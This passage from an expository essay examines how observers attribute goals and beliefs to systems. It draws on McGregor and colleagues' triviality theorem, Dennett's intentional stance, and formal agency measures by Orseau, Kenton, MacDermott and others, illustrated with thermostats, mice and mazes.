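For a deterministic policy, McGregor and colleagues build the environment from the policy itself. On each step the environment gives a random sensor reading and, with probability 3/4, a success. Once the system does anything the policy would not do, successes stop for ever. A system that always follows the policy fails n times in a row with probability (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A system that departs from the policy at its first action gets one chance, and succeeds with probability 3/4. If it first departs at its tenth action, it gets ten chances and fails about once in a million times. Any departure therefore leaves some chance of never succeeding, however small, which makes the policy uniquely optimal.

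The construction must never make success certain, because after that the system could do anything without lowering its chances, and other policies would be optimal too. The environment must also sometimes give a low reading, or it would not test what a thermostat does when the house is cold.

According to this attribution, the thermostat has no interest in temperature. It believes that its readings are random and that it will lose any chance of success unless it switches the heating on after every low reading and off after every high one. A thermostat wired in reverse has an equally good attribution, in which it believes it must do the opposite. Even a stone on a hillside has one, if we count lying still and rolling as its possible actions. In that attribution, the stone lies still because it believes that rolling even once would end its chance of success.

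### Utility functions over histories

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar argument in 2018 about utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how good it is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising the average value of some utility function. Some writers on AI had inferred that a very capable AI would have to pursue goals, because others could exploit it through a series of bad trades if it violated such axioms.

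Shah replied that an outcome can be a whole history of the world, including everything the agent does. For any policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent always follows the policy, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy then maximises expected utility. One of Shah's examples was a robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns value only to its twitching, but few people would say that it was pursuing a goal.

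This also works for random policies, but a random policy may not be the only one that maximises expected utility. If every history that a coin-tossing robot might produce has a utility of 1, the robot maximises expected utility, but so does a robot that always acts as if the coin had landed heads. This matches the result for success signals.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the preferences determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour instead, and find that very different attributions of goals and beliefs can fit the same policy. This is because an observer can infer preferences from behaviour only if the beliefs are already known, and vice versa. A woman who walks into a shop may want milk and believe that the shop sells it, or want stamps and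 believe that it sells those. Engineers who infer goals from behaviour, which they call inverse reinforcement learning, usually avoid half of this problem by treating the environment as known, but even then more than one goal generally fits.

### Acting as if success had not yet happened

An observer who attributes beliefs to a system will also want to know how those beliefs should change as the system acts and senses. McGregor and his co-authors give an example in which the natural method, applying Bayes' rule to what the system has done and sensed, goes wrong.

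On its first step, a system succeeds with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would succeed but action B would not. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where B would succeed but A would not. Its sensors cannot distinguish X from Y. Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.9 that the system is now in X, so an agent trying to succeed starting from this point would choose A.

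But the goal was to succeed at least once, counting from the beginning. If the system chooses A, its overall chance is 0.9, because A adds nothing in X, where the system has already succeeded, and doesn't work in Y. If it chooses B, its chance is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The optimal policy is therefore to choose B and ignore X, even though the system is nine times as likely to be in X as in Y.

People reason in the same way. Suppose someone can't remember whether she posted a job application, and can easily post another copy. She should act as if she hadn't posted it, because what she does now matters only if she hadn't.

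The attributed belief must therefore also take into account that no success has occurred yet. Given that, the system must be in Y, and B is the right choice. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating **value-laden filtering**. ("Filtering" is the usual term for updating beliefs step by step about something that changes.) They prove that if a policy is optimal for an environment at the start, then whatever the system goes on to do and sense, the rest of the policy is optimal for the environment updated in this way. If some other continuation were better, one could follow the original policy up to that point and then switch. This combined policy would have a higher chance of success, so the original could not have been optimal.

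It seems odd for a system to update on something that it has not observed and that, in this example, is probably false. The observer can always avoid this with a different attribution, in which the imagined environment is altered so that it never gives a second success. This does not change any policy's chance of at least one success, so the same policies are optimal, and ordinary Bayesian updating now works. The system believes with probability 0.9 that it is in X, but no action can bring a success there, so it chooses B in case it is in Y.

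An observer can therefore say either that the system is certain it is in Y or that it thinks it is probably in X, and both accounts fit everything it does. This ambiguity is not a problem if as-if beliefs are only a convenient way to describe behaviour. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer a system's real beliefs from its policy, because they cannot tell from the policy even where the system believes it is.

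### The driver with no memory

The proof about updating assumes that a system can follow one policy for a while and then switch to another. Switching requires some memory of what has happened, and real systems have limited memories. McGregor and his co-authors therefore also consider policies that are optimal only among those a limited system could follow. One of their examples is a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a well-known problem in decision theory.

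A driver on a motorway with infinitely many identical exits wants to take the second. She has no memory, so she cannot tell whether she has already passed an exit and has to follow the same rule at each one. She will take the first exit if she always turns off, and drive on for ever if she never does. If she continues with probability p at each exit, she takes the second with probability p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2.

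The only optimal policy for a driver with no memory is therefore random. This does not contradict the theorem about deterministic policies, because that theorem allows every possible policy, including ones that need memory, such as "continue once and then turn off". The argument about mixtures fails here because tossing a coin once to choose between always turning off and never turning off is different from tossing a coin at every exit. The driver also could not act on a single toss, because she would forget how the coin had landed.

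Once she has passed the first exit, she will succeed in the updated environment if she turns off at the next one. Another driver with no memory who turned off with probability 0.99 would almost certainly succeed there, but the absent-minded driver still turns off with probability 1/2. Her behaviour no longer fits the belief that updating would give her. An observer can attribute the original problem to her, but cannot describe her as revising her beliefs as she drives.

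This failure can also occur in machines that have some memory and do not act randomly. McGregor and colleagues construct a similar problem for a machine with any fixed number of memory states. They argue informally that its optimal policy is deterministic, yet the updated beliefs still do not fit its behaviour. This makes it harder to attribute changing beliefs to real animals and machines, all of which have limited memories.

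### Interpreting internal states

A policy describes only what a system does. An observer who could see the system's internal states might also try to interpret them as beliefs. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines when they count as beliefs. The observer chooses a model of a hypothetical world that produces the system's inputs, and an **interpretation map** that assigns a Bayesian belief about that world to each internal state. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the internal state, the new state's belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input.

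They illustrate this with machines that count. Suppose a device has two counters, both starting at 1, and someone repeatedly tosses a coin in front of it. One counter goes up by one for each head, and the other for each tail. A consistent interpretation is that the device is estimating the coin's bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1. After three heads and a tail, the counters stand at 4 and 2, and the belief assigned to this state gives the next toss a 4/6 (about 0.67) chance of heads.

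Another consistent interpretation is that the device is working out which of two coins it has been shown, one that lands heads three-quarters of the time or one that lands heads a quarter of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so only the difference between the counters matters. Here the difference is 2, so the odds are 9 to 1. On this interpretation, the device is 90 per cent sure that it has the first coin and expects heads with probability 0.70.

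The two interpretations give the device beliefs about different things and different estimates of how likely the next head is, but both fit every movement of the counters. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the internal dynamics alone cannot show which interpretation is correct. They leave open whether something else could, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), which builds on their definition, states that the observer, not the system, chooses the interpretation map. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects these maps with control theory, where "model" has a quite different meaning.

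Consistency does rule out some interpretations. Every system has a trivial interpretation that assigns the same belief to all its internal states. In a system with finitely many states, any other interpretation requires some changes of state to be impossible. Bayes' rule gives only one new belief for each old belief and input. If the same input could lead from a given state to several states, the interpretation must assign those states the same belief, at least when the old belief gave that input a nonzero probability. So if every input could take the system from any state to any other, all its states must be assigned the same belief.

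This makes exact consistency a fragile test. A counter that goes up to 1,000 and has a one-in-a-billion chance on each toss of jumping to a random number would count almost as well as any other, but it would have only the trivial interpretation. In other ways the test is too lenient. If the observer supposes that the device was certain some input would never come, any change of state is acceptable when it does, because Bayes' rule does not cover events of zero probability. Virgo and his co-authors expect similar definitions to exist for approximate inference, which would suit noisy systems such as cells much better.

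These interpretations contain beliefs but no goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals by using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, an agent receives incomplete information about a hidden state of the world, and its rewards depend on that state and its actions. An observer can interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if the observer can treat its internal states as consistent beliefs about the hidden state, and the machine always takes the best action given its current belief. Biehl and Virgo built an example from a problem that Edward Sondik had solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the world is in a particular one of two hidden states. The machine takes one action if the number is below about 0.119 and another if it is above.

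The machine never observes the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. The hidden world may also exist only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo note that even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting on the hidden world.

An observer can easily invent a problem of this kind, unrelated to heat, for a thermostat. Suppose the thermostat's only internal state is whether its last reading was low or high. The observer imagines a lamp that turns red or green at random every minute, causing a low reading when it is red and a high reading when it is green. She also imagines a reward for switching on when the lamp is red and off when it is green. After a low reading, the thermostat switches on. She can consistently interpret its state then as certainty that the lamp is red, and switching on as the best action, even though there is no lamp.

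The same trick works for any deterministic machine. The observer imagines a hidden world that always matches the machine's internal state, and a reward for whatever the machine does in that state. So looking inside a system doesn't solve the problem unless we also limit which worlds and rewards an observer may imagine. The thermostat also shows that an interpretation can be consistent even when the system doesn't explicitly represent the goal. No part of the thermostat represents the goal of matching the lamp, so there is nothing we could alter to make it prefer the opposite colour.

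### What triviality refutes

McGregor and colleagues describe their theorem as in a sense a "no-go theorem" for detecting agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal, given some beliefs. Everything passes the weak version of this test, which requires only that some such attribution be possible. The strong version, which requires an environment that specifies the policy, detects determinism rather than agency. The stone on the hillside would pass it, but *E. coli* would fail because it tumbles at random.

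Triviality also weakens any argument that a system has a goal because its behaviour maximises or minimises some quantity, since such a quantity always exists. The argument needs a further reason to think that this quantity, rather than one of the many others that fit, is related to what the system is for or what matters to it.

But a particular attribution can still be false. If we say in advance that the thermostat is trying to keep the house at 20 degrees and that its environment is an ordinary house with a boiler, reversing its connection proves us wrong, because the temperature moves away from 20. Attributions become irrefutable only when the observer can choose the goal and beliefs after seeing the whole policy.

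Limiting the goals also restores some content. Suppose we allow only utility functions that depend on the temperature of the house and stay the same from day to day. The reversed thermostat still maximises one of these, since it acts as if it wanted the house to be as far from 20 degrees as possible. But a device that warms an 18-degree house on Mondays and cools it on Tuesdays can maximise such a function only if the function assigns equal value to warming and cooling. An observer has to justify the limit. Temperature is a natural choice for a thermostat because we know what people use thermostats for, but the choice for a cell is less obvious.

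Some attributions are also much more useful than others. An observer can write down the environment that specifies a policy only if she already knows what the system would do in every situation, so she could not use that environment to predict anything new. Dennett's answer was to take the intentional stance towards a system only when it improves our predictions. McGregor and his co-authors acknowledge that their framework cannot rank attributions, which they regard as a crucial omission. They suspect the solution involves limits on memory and computation, since few real systems could have the beliefs that the trivial attributions require.

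They also point out that their attributions don't depend on the form in which a system holds a belief. A person may believe that there are seven biscuits in a jar without ever having thought that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The framework treats these beliefs as the same because they describe the same state of the jar. But the person might give the number at once and take several seconds to give its square, or get the square wrong. Such delays and mistakes are evidence about how the person processes information, and a theory based only on whether actions are optimal has to leave them out.

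The fact that every system has as-if goals also does not show that nothing really has goals. When the woman in the earlier example walks to the shop for milk, an observer can always say that she believes any other step would ruin her chances for ever. This silly account fits her behaviour perfectly, but it does not make it any less likely that she wants milk. It means only that fitting her behaviour is not enough reason to say that she does.

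## The intentional stance and when it is justified

McGregor and colleagues showed that for every system, some attribution of goals fits its behaviour, so fit is too low a standard for attributing goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a higher one. He argued that we are justified in describing a system by its beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what it will do, and when other methods would miss something or take much more work. He called this way of predicting the **intentional stance**. "Intentional" here means "about something", as a belief can be about the weather, rather than "on purpose".

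### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett compares three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. Someone who takes the **physical stance** works it out from the state of every circuit and the laws of physics. In principle this works for anything made of matter, but for a computer it would take far too long. Someone who takes the **design stance** relies on what the parts are for, and can follow the program's instructions to the same move without knowing what the circuits are made of. Someone who takes the **intentional stance** asks which move would be best for a player who knows the rules, can see the board and wants to win. An opponent can do this without having read the program. Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in any other practical way.

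Both shortcuts can give wrong predictions. The design stance fails if someone spills coffee into the machine, because the program does not describe what wet circuits do. The intentional stance fails in that case too. It also fails if the program works exactly as written but contains a blunder, because an opponent who expects the best move will then expect the wrong one.

*True Believers* (1981) gives the method in more detail. We first treat the system as rational. We then work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true. Limiting ourselves to beliefs the system ought to have rules out many others that would fit its behaviour. The woman walking to the shop can see the roadworks, so she ought to believe that the street is closed. The belief that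 one wrong step would ruin her chances for ever also fits everything she does, but nothing she has seen supports it.

The same essay applies the method to a lectern. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett objects that we gain nothing by describing it this way. We already knew that the lectern would not move, and we chose the belief and desire to match.

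A thermostat is harder to classify. Dennett was willing to say that it has a few simple beliefs and desires, but he pointed out that little ties them to heat, because the same device, connected differently, could control the water level in a tank. He then imagined giving it an eye that could detect people shivering, the ability to order fuel, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it was probably in a cold place if it learned that it was in Winnipeg in December. Each addition leaves fewer surroundings in which the device would work, so it becomes more natural to say that its beliefs are about the warmth of a house. Dennett saw no point in this series at which real belief begins.

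### What someone would miss without it

Dennett's main argument for the intentional stance involves imaginary Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. A Martian and an Earthling watch a woman answer a telephone call from her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this only by tracking an enormous number of particles, and the Earthling's success from one side of a telephone call would seem miraculous to the Martian.

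The Martian also misses what the husband's possible trips to buy wine have in common, and more calculation of the same kind would not show him. The husband could have gone to any of several wine shops, by any of several roads, and paid with notes or coins. These trips are physically very different, but they all end with him at the door with a bottle, and the Martian calculates only the one that happens.

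*Real Patterns* (1991) tries to make precise the idea that an observer can miss a pattern that is really there. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has noticed it. He discusses pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90. Each picture starts as a row of black and white blocks, ten dots wide, and a machine then adds a certain amount of error. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If only 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, one can instead state the rule, which takes a few bits, and list the nine exceptions, which takes about 10 bits each, or 90 in all. With 10 per cent wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 420 bits, and with 25 per cent about 730. At 50 per cent, the list of exceptions is as long as the list of dots, so stating the rule no longer shortens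 the description.

He then turns to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. A single rule determines each cell's next state. If two of its eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on. Otherwise, it will be off. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An observer who recognises a glider can predict at once that in 100 steps it will be 25 cells further down and to the right. To get the same answer from the rule on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, the observer would have to apply it 250,000 times. Predicting from the glider's pattern is risky, since a stray cell that is on in the glider's path can destroy it, but it takes far less computation.

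The rule covers only single cells and their neighbours, not gliders or movement. Even so, people have shown how to build a working computer on a large enough grid, using streams of gliders as signals. That computer could run a chess program. Someone who knew how to read its moves from the grid could predict them by asking what a good player would do, even though every cell still follows the same rule.

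### Goals that no part states

A system can have patterns of this kind without any part that describes its goal. In Dennett's best example, the designer of a chess program told him that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But no line of the program stated that the queen should come out early, or anything equivalent. The tendency resulted from many other instructions working together.

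This program would fail the test for explicit representation, at least for that goal, because it has no separable part that someone could edit to make it keep its queen at home. Dennett did not think this made the attribution any less true. On his account, we first find that the intentional stance works, and then look inside for states that we can interpret as representations because of the part they play in producing the behaviour. This reverses the usual order of explanation, in which we conclude that a thing has beliefs after finding representations inside it. He expected to find such states in complicated animals, since he could not see how else a brain of limited size could cope with so many situations.

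Dennett's position is a mild kind of realism about beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that having a belief requires something like a sentence in the head, in a "language of thought", while other philosophers have denied that beliefs exist at all. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity figures in true statements about when the object will fall over, although it is not a part that anyone could find by cutting the object open.

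### Objections to the criterion

One objection is that if a goal exists only when someone finds it useful to attribute it, it seems to depend on the observer. Dennett replied that we can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. The glider would be 25 cells away even if nobody had thought of gliders. This seems right, though it allows more than one description to succeed. Dennett accepted that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same person and make somewhat different predictions, yet do about equally well because each put different actions down to error. He thought there might then be no further fact about which beliefs she really had. Someone who wants to know whether a system has a goal of its own may find this hard to accept.

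The philosopher Ned Block raised a different objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. The intentional stance would predict the machine's behaviour as well as it predicts a person's, but Block thought it obvious that the machine would have no thoughts. Dennett replied that nobody could build one. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Even if each input were only a yes or a no, a table with a row for every sequence of 300 inputs would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that conversed as well would have to produce its replies in some cleverer way.

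Block's defenders can answer that an impossible machine still refutes a claim about what belief *is*. But the objection that the machine is impossible has more force if we treat the stance as a guide to things that actually exist. A simple thermostat's policy fits in a table with two rows, so a description in terms of desires would be hardly any shorter. The more rows a table would need, the more space a short description in terms of goals can save.

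Whether a system plans does not affect how much the intentional stance shortens its description. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network maps a position directly to a move, so it can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

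An observer can also predict an action correctly without knowing what caused it. Suppose the woman needs milk and also likes talking to a friend who works in the shop. The observer could predict her walk from either desire, but perhaps only one of them made her go. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts two accounts of reasons. For philosophers who follow Donald Davidson, a reason is a state of the agent that causes the action, whereas under the intentional stance it is only the best explanation that anyone could give for the action.

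Dennett answered that a complete causal account can leave something unexplained. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he describes two boxes joined by a wire. Pressing one button on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing the other makes a green light flash. Scientists find that each press sends a long string of digits, almost never the same one twice. They can trace, step by step, how any string leads to its light, but they can't find what all the "red" strings have in common. Each box contains a computer with its own large store of facts about the world. One button sends a statement that is true according to the first computer's store, the other sends one that is false according to it, and the second computer checks the statement against its own store.

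The story shows that attributing beliefs can explain a regularity that the wiring diagram doesn't, but it doesn't help us choose between two attributions that predict the same thing. To find out why the woman walks to the shop, we could check whether she still goes on her friend's day off.

A method that assumes rationality also cannot predict people's mistakes. The philosopher Stephen Stich described a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents, takes a 25-cent coin and gives 11 cents in change instead of 13. No sensible set of beliefs would lead him to do that. Dennett agreed that we have to switch to the design stance to explain such a slip, and doubted that a precise false belief lay behind it. Anyone who wants to measure how well a goal predicts behaviour therefore has to decide how many mistakes to allow.

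### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They contrast two kinds of description. A **device** description states directly how the system responds to its inputs. An **agent** description states a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available action for reaching it. If the agent descriptions together give the observed actions a probability of *a*, and the device descriptions give them a probability of *d*, and the observer begins with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

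P(agent | behaviour) = a / (a + d)

Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves us to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. Orseau and colleagues think the thermostat is a borderline case for the intentional stance, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.

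They tested the method on a triangle that moves about a small maze with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions let each move depend only on the previous move and what is directly in front of the triangle. In the agent descriptions, the triangle wants to reach one particular balloon and takes a best step towards it some fraction of the time. The calculation averages over the four balloons and all possible error rates. Lower surprisal means a description predicted the path better.

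| What the triangle did | Surprisal as a device | Surprisal as an agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circled for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for a device |

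The inefficient route gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it is a longer path through a difficult part of the maze, and simple reactions poorly explain how the triangle got there at all. The last row is less informative. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have given a surprisal of 138.6, so neither description helped predict the moves. The calculation only compares the two descriptions, so it favours one even when both predict poorly.

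The result also depends on what the observer allows an agent to do. In another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns round before it arrives and goes to a different one. The path has a surprisal of 64.5 if the triangle is described as a device and 92.1 if it is described as an agent with a single fixed goal, so the device description fits much better. But if the agent descriptions allow for an occasional change of goal, the surprisal falls to 30.3 and the agent description fits better by an even larger margin. Allowing for this is reasonable because people do change their minds, but the observer has to know that beforehand.

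### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticise the approach of Orseau and colleagues for considering only actual behaviour. Their example is a stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe perfectly. Judged only by what it does, the stone is as good at stopping water as something that wanted to stop it. They also object that the approach cannot work when a system makes a single choice between two options, because the description of that choice is already too short to be shortened.

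Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The stone would not change if the pipe were wider, but a profit-maximising firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become less willing to pay.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times in ten and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it aims for only three times in four. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. The experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left nine times in ten, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The two probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should start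 trying to go left. It should do the same if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four.

A further step separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The experimenter arranges for the cheese to arrive wherever the mouse is. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system under several assumptions, including that every agent always responds optimally to a change in its circumstances. Without such assumptions, the procedure can find agents where there are none.

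A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it keeps switching the cooler on whenever the house is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards gradually shape a program's behaviour. The training process would have produced a different program in a different environment, but the finished program generally does not adapt. By the same reasoning, a single bacterium would presumably fail if swimming towards food suddenly became harmful, while a population of bacteria that evolved over many generations might pass.

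Ashby's homeostat, however, seems to pass on its own, because it found new settings after he reversed one of its connections. No part of it represents the magnets' resting place, so adapting to changed consequences doesn't require an explicitly represented goal.

The test works only if the system can find out about the change. A woman who doesn't know that a cooler has replaced her heater will also turn the dial up when she feels cold. We don't conclude that she has no goals, because we know how to tell her about the replacement. With an unfamiliar system, it may be hard to say whether it failed to adapt or never detected the change.

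### Predicting better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it has a goal. Its measure, **maximum entropy goal-directedness**, takes the system's choices and a utility function as inputs.

1. For each average utility that a system could achieve, from the worst to the best, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.
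2. Of all these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Subtract how well one would do by guessing every action with equal probability.

In symbols, the score is the largest value, over the policies π found in the first step, of

E[ln π(action) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and E is the average over what the system does. If the system makes several choices, the scores for the separate choices add up.

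Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which better serves a goal, and picks the better one 90 per cent of the time. The policy that predicts it best also picks the better action with probability 0.9. The average surprisal of the system's choices is then −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats. Predicting by coin toss would give an average surprisal of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so the goal improves the prediction by 0.368 nats per choice. Over 20 choices the improvement is about 7.4 nats, which means the observed behaviour is typically some 1,600 times as probable under the goal as under coin tossing.

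MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a system that picks the better action 80 per cent of the time, for which the gain is 0.19 nats. The gain is 0.693 if the system never makes a mistake, and zero if it picks the better action half the time. In Lee and McShea's study, about 52 per cent of the moves *E. coli* made were in the right direction. If we treat each move as a choice between towards and away, the gain is about 0.0008, so it takes about 1,250 moves to gather one nat of evidence.

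A system that picks the better action 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.368, because a system that reliably does the wrong thing is just as predictable. The reversed thermostat therefore scores as high for a temperature of 20 degrees as the normal one does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such systems a negative score instead. Doubling every utility does not change the score, and a system always scores zero for anything it cannot affect.

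A test of the measure used a simulated walker that crosses a grid of 40 squares towards a goal in the corner, beside a cliff, with gusts of wind that can blow it towards the edge. As more of the walker's moves became random, its score fell almost to zero. Enlarging the goal makes the task easier, and doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying, so the best policy's score would be expected to fall steadily as the goal grew. It fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, but rose slightly to 18.9 with four.

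In a second version of the calculation, a small neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the walker. The resulting scores stayed between 32 and 36 however large the goal was. The walker always headed for the nearest goal square, so a utility function that rewarded only the nearest squares predicted it better than the one it was following.

### What the observer still has to choose

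Each of these methods avoids trivial attributions by excluding them in advance. Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals in the maze, and "to take exactly the path it took" was not among them. MacDermott and colleagues measure only goals about states of the world and leave out the system's own actions. They note that if these were included, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score. The result also depends on which choices one counts. *E. coli* might score higher if it is treated as choosing between swimming on and tumbling when the concentration is rising than if it is treated as choosing between moving towards higher concentrations and moving away from them.

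Weighing descriptions by their length could avoid the need to hand-pick goals, since an attribution tailored to one policy is as long as the policy itself. For a general version of their method, Orseau, McGill and Legg suggest halving a description's weight for every extra bit. But anyone can turn an agent description into a device description by adding a fixed program that works out the best action for any goal. The agent description's advantage can therefore never exceed the length of that program, however much behaviour the observer sees. Penalising slow calculations as well creates the opposite problem. The penalty covers the planning calculations in device descriptions but not those in agent descriptions, so nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose an extra penalty on agents. The observer chooses the size of that penalty, which affects which systems count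 as agents.

The methods also disagree about particular cases. Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case, while Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent by itself. It would score close to the maximum on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if the observer thought to measure temperature. Kenton and colleagues' method also requires the observer to specify which quantities describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them. MacDermott and colleagues show that one can write the same mouse example with or without mechanisms, and that the method finds an agent only in the version with them.

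Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that such measures show only how well a model fits a system. One of their weaker arguments is that a mouse in a maze with no cheese would count as seeking cheese, because every way of walking is then equally good. But every way of walking scores zero on the measure they criticise. Their mouse beside a black hole also scores zero, because it ends up in the hole whatever it does. When every policy achieves the same result, the first step of the calculation leaves random guessing as the only policy, so no behaviour can score above zero.

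Their point about the detail of a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry, and watching more behaviour of the same kind will not show which. They also doubt that looking inside would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the classifiers' internal numbers which task each had learned, and did no better than chance. Their method could not find the goal, but another method might.

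*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument, that four common conditions for being an agent each depend on a prior choice. First, an agent must have a boundary, but someone feeling her way with a stick could be an agent that includes the stick or one that does not. Second, it must be the source of its own actions, which depends on the causal variables in the model. Third, it must have a meaningful goal, which requires some principle for ruling out goals such as a rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Fourth, it must adapt to its inputs, but a policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, and fixed if only a change in the rule does. The paper calls such a set of choices a **reference frame** and concludes that whether something is an agent always depends on the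 reference frame.

In physics, something can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger may be at rest relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone can convert one speed into the other. No such conversion yet exists between frames for agency, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which does not follow from there being several. They mention predictive power as a possible way of choosing, and if some frames predict better than others, the choice is not arbitrary.

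Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. That is more a restatement of the disagreement than an argument against the view. They instead classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems only react, Class II systems also have a memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules through their activity. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents. But they put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. The boundary of Class III is also unclear, because it depends on what counts as the rule. A thermostat that learns when a family gets up has changed its rule if the rule is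 "heat at six", but has changed only its memory if the rule is "heat at the time stored in memory".

An observer can still choose a description honestly if she fixes it before she sees the behaviour she wants to predict. If she describes thermostats by the temperature of the house, she can test that description on a hundred new thermostats, and it could fail. Saying that a lectern loves the centre of civilisation gives her no such test. Testing descriptions this way is enough to separate useful attributions from trivial ones, but it does not always pick out the goal we would have named.

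The frog that snaps at flies is a case of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect one thing only by way of another, it scores at least as high for the nearer thing as for the further one. Suppose every small moving speck in a pond is a fly, and a frog gets fed only by catching specks. The frog will then score at least as high for catching specks as for getting food. If someone flicks pellets past it and it snaps at those too, a desire for specks predicts its behaviour better than a desire for food. But if the frog wants specks, catching a pellet is a success and not a mistake. Dennett also says we should attribute the desires a system ought to have, given its biological needs, and by that standard the frog wants food and has made a mistake. The two parts of his account give different answers here, and none of the three measures includes the second part.

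## Whether reaching a goal requires an internal model

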